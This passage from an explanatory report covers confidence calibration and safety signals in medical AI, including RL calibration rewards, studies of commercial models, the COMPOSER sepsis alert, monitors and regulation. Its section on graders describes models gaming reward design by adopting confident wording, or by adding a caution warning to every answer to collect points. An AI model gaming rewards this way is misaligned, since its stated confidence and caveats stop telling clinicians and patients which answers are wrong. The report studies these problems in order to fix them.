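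After training on correctness alone, the model was right 63% of the time with a calibration error of 37%, so it must have stated close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer. The calibration reward corrected this overconfidence on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. On the six other data sets, the model's stated confidence was still off by an average of 21 percentage points.

The MedQA result is encouraging because the confidence training involved no medical questions. But the calibration error was five times as high as on trivia, and the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose only from 0.51 to 0.66. If a clinician compared one right answer with one wrong answer, the wrong one would have the higher confidence about a third of the time. On a test of common sense, training didn't reduce the calibration error (28.2% before and 29.3% after). The model is also outdated,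 since its accuracy was 51% and newer models score around 90% on similar exams.

Other researchers have trained models to express confidence on medical tasks directly. *CARE* (2026) adds a confidence term to the reward for models that answer questions about medical images, and reports the best accuracy and lowest calibration error of the methods it compared on three benchmarks. In *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a model trained to state its confidence made fewer wrong recommendations than untrained models on multiple-choice image questions because it abstained when its confidence was low. The untrained models kept making recommendations however difficult the data set was.

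*From Answers to Arguments* (2026) trained a model to attach a low, medium or high confidence to each diagnosis. In a test on 50 cases with five attempts at each, the share of all answers that were wrong but marked "high" fell from 17.4% to 3.1%. Answers marked "high" were right 82.2% of the time. Together, these figures imply that the model marked only about a sixth of its answers "high", so part of the improvement came from using the label rarely.

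### Graders that reward the wording

The calibration rewards need a known correct answer. Open-ended advice often has none, so developers instead use a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Bani-Harouni and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard reward models favour answers with high stated confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) traces this to human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Retraining the reward model hasn't reliably solved the problem. In the trivia test, two methods that retrain it had calibration errors of 33% and 36%, about the same as the untrained model.

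A grader that rewards caution can be just as unhelpful. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct diagnosis and an extra 0.3 for a warning such as "this may be wrong, please see a specialist". If p is the probability that the diagnosis is correct, an answer earns p + 0.3 on average with the warning and p without it. The warning adds 0.3 points whether p is 30% or 99%, so the model learns to include it in every answer, which doesn't help anyone find the wrong ones. If the grader never checks the diagnosis, the correct answer for the man with chest pain earns no more than a wrong one with the same warning.

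A model's caution is informative only if it reduces the model's reward when the answer is right. The squared-error reward does this, because stating 60% for a correct answer loses 0.16 points. A fixed reward for abstaining does too, because the model gives up the point it might have earned. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Its data sets included a collection of mathematics problems. The models still had to be graded against correct answers.

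### The KL penalty

RL for language models often subtracts another penalty from the reward, β × KL(new model‖earlier model), which grows as the new model's token probabilities move away from the earlier model's. The same formula keeps some treatment policies close to doctors' choices, but here the reference is an earlier version of the model.

The KL penalty measures how far a model has moved from an earlier version and contains no information about patients. If the earlier model gave a fatal dose 90% of the time and the right dose 10% of the time, a new model that always gave the right dose would have a divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.3. One that always gave the fatal dose would have a divergence of log(1/0.9) = 0.1. The penalty for the correction would be about 22 times the penalty for the error. A low KL penalty therefore shows that the model has changed little, not that its advice is safe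 or its confidence accurate. Damani and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so their improvement in calibration came from the reward.

### Medical tests of commercial models

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models 2,000 medical exam questions from the MedMCQA collection, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

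| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7% |

Gemini 2.5 was second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. Calibration varied more by specialty than by model. The average calibration error was 4.1% for skin conditions and 14.1% for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Boie and colleagues did not control for how hard or ambiguous the questions were, so the specialty itself may not be the cause of the difference.

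Some of the calibration error is noise. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 90%, even a perfectly calibrated model's observed accuracy would differ from its true accuracy by about 2.4 points on average, and sorting the answers into bins adds more noise. A model that was always right but always stated 90% confidence would have a calibration error of 10%, so Boie and colleagues are wrong to interpret that figure as at least one confident mistake in every ten decisions. A low calibration error doesn't mean that the stated confidence is useful either, because a model can have a low calibration error by stating its average accuracy every time.

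Exam questions supply all the facts needed to answer them, but clinicians often have to decide with incomplete information. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) varied how uncertain or incomplete the clinical information looked. GPT-5 stated slightly less confidence than its accuracy justified. GPT-4o was overconfident throughout, and an open model from Mistral was right about half the time while stating close to 100% confidence. Accuracy hardly fell as the signs of uncertainty grew stronger, so a well-calibrated model would have kept its confidence about the same. The paper criticises GPT-4o for not lowering its confidence in response to those signs, but the problem was that its confidence was too high from the start.

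Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, the newest models in the medical tests, had the best scores for matching confidence to diagnosis in *DDX-TRACE* (2026). Several open models and models adapted to medicine or radiology had negative scores. They often listed a plausible diagnosis but gave too much of their confidence to the wrong ones. The published figures may not describe the models that hospitals are now considering, because none of these studies tested GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4, and calibration error on MedMCQA halved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

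### Other languages and patients' own photographs

Switching from English to another language can lower a model's accuracy more than its confidence. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models on general questions in English and 13 other languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points but confidence by only 1.8. Confidence also became slightly less useful for identifying errors. Fitting a separate temperature for each language reduced the calibration error from 4.1% to 2.9%, while reusing the English temperature made the models underconfident by 2.1 points.

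There is less medical evidence on differences between languages. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found that two open models were strongly overconfident on exam questions, and that scaling their confidence with a single temperature removed most of the calibration error. The Arabic and English questions came from different exams, so the study can't separate the effect of language from that of question difficulty. Even after calibration improved, withholding uncertain answers helped substantially only for the most accurate model.

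Stated confidence was least useful on photographs patients took of their own skin. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) asked three models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Over 318 cases, ratings for the leading diagnosis averaged 4.1 to 4.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5. They were nearly the same for photographs dermatologists found easy and those they found difficult. A clinic that referred only the low-confidence cases to a dermatologist would miss most of the difficult ones.

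## Using the signals in hospitals

Before a hospital can use a safety signal, it has to decide which scores need a response, who handles those cases, what that person does instead of following the model, and what to record afterwards. COMPOSER, a sepsis predictor from the University of California San Diego, is a useful example because its developers have published most of these choices and the patient outcomes.

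### How COMPOSER declines to judge

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained and tested on 515,720 patients in emergency departments and intensive care units at two academic medical centres. The model first condenses a patient's record into a form that depends less on missing tests and local habits. It then compares the result with stored cases from patients with sepsis and from patients without it. If the record doesn't resemble either group closely enough, the model labels the case "indeterminate". Otherwise, a neural network estimates the patient's risk. The comparison is a form of conformal prediction, used here to reject unfamiliar records rather than to return a set of possible diagnoses.

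Across more than 6 million predictions, the software rejected about 20% of those for patients without sepsis and 8% of those for patients with it. For a median of only 1.1% of septic patients across the groups tested, it rejected every prediction during the period when a warning would have counted.

In intensive care at the second medical centre, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network set to the same 80% sensitivity. In a 20-bed unit, that is a little under one false alarm an hour instead of about six. The difference can't be credited to the conformal check alone, because the ordinary network also lacked the step that condenses the record. The share of alarms that were correct was similar, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the ordinary network. If these percentages and the false-alarm rates count the same alarms, COMPOSER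 must also have raised about 84% fewer correct alarms, perhaps because it produced fewer repeat alarms for the same patient.

Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how staff should treat indeterminate cases differently from low-risk ones. They suggest sorting the indeterminate cases by risk score and by the amount of missing data, so that patients with too few results could get more laboratory tests.

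### From the score to the nurse

In December 2022, the university connected COMPOSER to the patient records of two emergency departments that together see about 100,000 patients a year. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the software calculated each patient's score every hour. The team set the alert threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases, and in earlier tests about one alert in five was correct at that threshold.

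When a nurse opened the chart of a patient above the threshold, an alert appeared with the model's main reasons. The nurse could answer that there was no suspected infection, that tests or treatment for sepsis were already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. The first answer silenced the alert for 8 hours and the others for 12. The team sent the alerts to nurses because nurses open charts often. An emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and miss an alert that appears only in an open chart.

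Before the launch, doctors reviewed the model's output in real time without showing it to the nurses, and the team adjusted the algorithm in response. After the launch, the departments averaged 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses said they would notify a doctor in more than half of cases, and they closed about 5.9% of alerts without answering.

The published workflow includes no message for an indeterminate case, so a nurse would apparently see nothing, just as for a patient with a low score. The check reduces false alarms, but staff don't find out when the model couldn't assess a patient.

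*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a later version that uses a language model to handle one kind of uncertainty. When a score falls in a range where few alerts are correct, the model assesses 19 possible conditions, including severe sepsis and illnesses that resemble it, such as a clot in the lung. This version still uses the conformal check to reject unfamiliar records, so the extra step helps only with borderline scores.

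### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. They used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened without COMPOSER, based on earlier trends, the season, and patients' age and severity of illness.

| | Before | Expected without COMPOSER | After |
|---|---|---|---|
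| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

The estimated benefit is 1.9 percentage points, or 22 fewer deaths. Observed mortality fell by only 0.8 points, and the other 1.1 points come from the estimate that mortality would otherwise have risen. That estimate may be right, since much of the period after the launch was in winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse. But its 95% interval ran from 9.8% to 13.0%, so the observed 9.5% was just below it. The fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals.

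The number of alerts is another reason for caution. At 235 a month, there were about 1,100 in the study period. If one in five was correct, as in the earlier tests, the alerts identified only about 225 patients with sepsis. Sepsis killed about one in ten patients to begin with, so preventing 22 deaths in this group would mean preventing nearly every expected death. The alerts may have been more accurate in practice than in the tests, or the project may have made staff more watchful for sepsis in general.

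The way the study identified sepsis could also have exaggerated the benefit. The study counted patients only if doctors had ordered blood cultures and given at least four days of antibiotics, which are the kinds of care an alert encourages. If COMPOSER led doctors to treat some milder cases they would previously have left untreated, those patients would have been counted and lowered the death rate. The number of sepsis patients did rise, from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, although winter could explain this and the patients' average severity did not change.

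Patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would notify a doctor. For an 80-year-old man with typical results, the expected time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours, compared with 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. The alert could plausibly save lives this way, but nurses were probably more likely to call a doctor about patients who already looked septic.

Even if COMPOSER saved lives, the study doesn't show that the uncertainty check was responsible. Both departments used the same version, so no patient was scored by COMPOSER without the check. The launch also brought a new alert, staff training and months of attention to sepsis. Boussina and colleagues did not measure what happened to patients without sepsis, so they can't say how many received unnecessary antibiotics.

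### A second opinion on a commercial product

COMPOSER's developers could build an uncertainty check into their own model, but a hospital that buys a product usually can't, because the vendor keeps its workings secret. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that needs only the product's answer, for software that detects bleeding in the brain. The check, called the Ensemble Monitoring Model, consists of five networks with different designs, each trained to detect the same bleeds. It reports the percentage of the networks that agree with the product's answer. Depending on that percentage, the radiologist can accept the answer, look more closely or ask a colleague.

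The team tested the monitor on nearly 3,000 brain-scan studies and compared the errors it helped correct with the false alarms it raised. When the product reported a bleed, the gains in accuracy substantially outweighed the false alarms, regardless of how common bleeds were. When the product reported no bleed, the gains were modest where bleeds were common, and false alarms often outweighed them where bleeds were rare.

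For example, suppose the product correctly classifies 90% of scans with a bleed and 90% of scans without one. Also suppose the monitor flags 60% of the product's errors and 10% of its correct answers.

| Bleeds per 1,000 scans | Product's answer | Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Bleed | 54 | 9 |
| 100 | No bleed | 6 | 81 |
| 300 | Bleed | 42 | 27 |
| 300 | No bleed | 18 | 63 |

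When 100 scans in 1,000 show a bleed, the radiologist has to recheck 13 or 14 correct "no bleed" answers for each missed bleed the monitor finds. When 300 do, the radiologist has to recheck only three or four. An emergency department and an outpatient clinic could therefore need different thresholds for the same product. The right threshold also depends on how serious a missed bleed is compared with an unnecessary recheck, and many radiologists would willingly recheck 14 scans to find one potentially fatal bleed.

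The monitor tends to fail on scans that are also hard for radiologists, such as those with very faint bleeds or features that look like blood. As with any ensemble, all five networks could make the same mistake. Fang and colleagues also found that performance differed by gender, age and race. A hospital that wanted a similar monitor for another disease would need a new set of labelled scans, although most of the benefit came from the first quarter of the training data. The results come from a data set, so they don't show how radiologists would respond to the alerts during a busy shift.

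### What doctors do with unsafe advice

Hospitals often rely on the doctor to catch a bad recommendation. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran et al., 2025) tested whether doctors do this. The study put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor before and after seeing advice. The doctors believed the advice came from an AI system, but the researchers had written it. The advice was safe for four patients and a dangerous underdose or overdose for the other two.

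Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. The figure rises to 92% when it includes cases where they asked for a senior opinion, leaving about 6 of the 76 unsafe recommendations neither stopped nor questioned. Doctors said they would also stop 29% of the safe recommendations.

The 29% of safe recommendations that doctors stopped matters because real systems should give unsafe advice far less often than one time in three. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations were harmful and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 17 harmful recommendations and 284 safe ones. Only about one in 18 of their interventions would prevent harm. The others might do little harm, or they might deprive patients of better treatment.

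Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for 19 of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not pay more attention to its explanations or return more often to the patient's chart and monitor. One of the explanations resembled a confidence signal from an RL policy, because it described how much better the system rated its recommended dose than the alternatives.

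Junior doctors requested a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%, so a hospital that relies on this safeguard needs a senior doctor available. The "nurse" also tried to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation. Two junior doctors gave in and accepted advice they had first decided to stop.

The unsafe doses in the study were extreme, and the doctors had no time pressure. Doctors on a real ward may therefore miss more errors, especially subtle ones. The study also presented unsafe advice with as much confidence as safe advice, so it didn't test whether a warning would help.

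### Showing uncertainty or hiding the prediction

Combining a person with an AI system doesn't reliably improve decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of experiments in many fields, found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. People sometimes relied on the AI too much and sometimes too little.

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software suggested the right answer and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. They tended to feel more confident with the software on, but their confidence did not track the software's accuracy.

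Displaying uncertainty could help if it led people to rely on the software only when it was likely to be right. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) complained that current software "will never say that it doesn't know". Shashikumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a message about unusual cases helped people notice and correct a model's mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), a study of a gullet condition, the AI's output was often unstable in the cases where it misled examiners, so a warning based on that instability might have flagged some of them. But the examiners were not shown the AI's confidence, and the autism researchers have only planned to add such a display.

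Fang and colleagues report that doctors are more likely to use a prediction when it comes with clear confidence information. Because this information affects what doctors do, a badly calibrated confidence figure is dangerous. The finding doesn't show that doctors make better decisions when they have it.

Another option is to hide doubtful predictions. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, using records from emergency departments in Nashville and Boston. One model predicted at arrival whether a patient would die or need intensive care, and another predicted at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. A separate auditor model hid predictions that were likely to be uncertain.

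The clinicians' original decisions came from the records, but the researchers simulated how they would respond to the AI. The simulated clinicians changed a decision only if the AI rated the patient as sicker than they had. They always accepted such a prediction for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, or had several chronic conditions or a severe complaint. For other patients, they accepted it 20% of the time. The table gives the AUROC for each arrangement.

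| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Both, every prediction shown | Both, uncertain predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, Nashville | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773 |
| Arrival, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.807 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.916 |

At arrival, the AI ranked patients better than the clinicians did, and hiding its uncertain predictions removed nearly all of its benefit. At discharge, the clinicians were better, and hiding uncertain predictions prevented most of the damage. The clinician and AI together outperformed each alone only at discharge in Nashville. A hospital therefore needs to know whether the AI or its clinicians are better at a task before deciding whether to hide uncertain predictions.

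The discharge results need some caution. Nearly half the patients counted as returning within 30 days, a surprisingly high share, and the clinicians' decisions predicted these returns suspiciously well. The outcome may partly record the clinicians' own decisions to admit patients. Real clinicians might also learn to treat every prediction they see as reliable, as Brown and colleagues warn, and would then be more vulnerable to errors the auditor missed.

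### Monitoring and records

Thresholds and staffing plans go out of date as patients and equipment change. COMPOSER's dashboard tracks the median of each input and shows when it leaves its normal range. This could catch a change of units or a broken data feed before any outcomes are available. Every two weeks, the team also checks how many sepsis cases the model catches and how many of its alerts are correct. If either figure falls too far, the team must retrain the model under a plan agreed in advance. They had not needed to do so by the time the study was published.

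Shashikumar and colleagues also propose tracking the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate cases and adjusting the model if that share rises. Unlike counting missed cases, tracking this share doesn't require diagnoses, so it could reveal a shift early. It would not reveal new patients whom the model wrongly classifies as familiar.

A useful record has to include what staff did. Zhao recommends reporting how a system presents its advice, how long staff take to respond, when they override that advice and whom they call. Otherwise the hospital can't tell whether a bad outcome followed from the model's advice or from a decision to ignore it. A correct alert can also be counted as false if a nurse responds to it and early treatment prevents organ failure, because the patient may then never meet the definition of sepsis.

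Zhao adds that the right response depends on whether a mistake can be reversed, so a doubtful drug dose should not be given until someone with the authority to stop it has reviewed it.

### What regulators require

Binding rules on medical AI mostly concern a product's overall performance, not its uncertainty about each patient. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy and known risks in its instructions, design it for human oversight, and monitor it after sale. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need outside certification. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for these devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

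In the US, device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. The law also lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve in advance a plan for future changes to a device, and COMPOSER's retraining plan follows this approach. In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require makers to collect safety data after sale and report serious incidents. None of these rules requires a device to show a clinician how uncertain its output is for a particular patient.

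Guidance goes further but isn't binding. In 2021, the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published joint principles that call for clear information about a model's limitations and for monitoring after launch. Fang and colleagues say few guidelines yet cover how a system should communicate its confidence in real time. They want regulators to make vendors provide monitoring as a condition of use, and suggest that the American College of Radiology include monitoring in its accreditation of imaging centres. Rules for language models are less settled. Stanford HAI's web page for *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) lists an October 2026 response to an FDA request for advice on regulating medical devices that use generative AI.

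### Testing the signal on its own

A trial would have to randomise patients or wards to the same model with and without a safety signal to isolate the signal's effect. The COMPOSER study had no such comparison, and the simulation with 38 doctors involved neither real patients nor a warning. Zhao describes prospective studies of medical RL in general as scarce. A trial of a penalty would compare a policy trained with it to one trained without it, which would be hard to justify if the policy trained without it were known to recommend dangerous doses.

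Brown and colleagues propose a trial with three groups, in which clinicians see every prediction, only those that pass the auditor, or none. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of hiding predictions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sepsis mortality from 10% to 9%, a trial would need about 13,500 patients in each of two groups. The two San Diego departments, which treated about eight sepsis patients a day, would take more than nine years to enrol that many. A trial that measured unnecessary antibiotics or time to treatment would need far fewer patients, but would leave the effect on survival uncertain.
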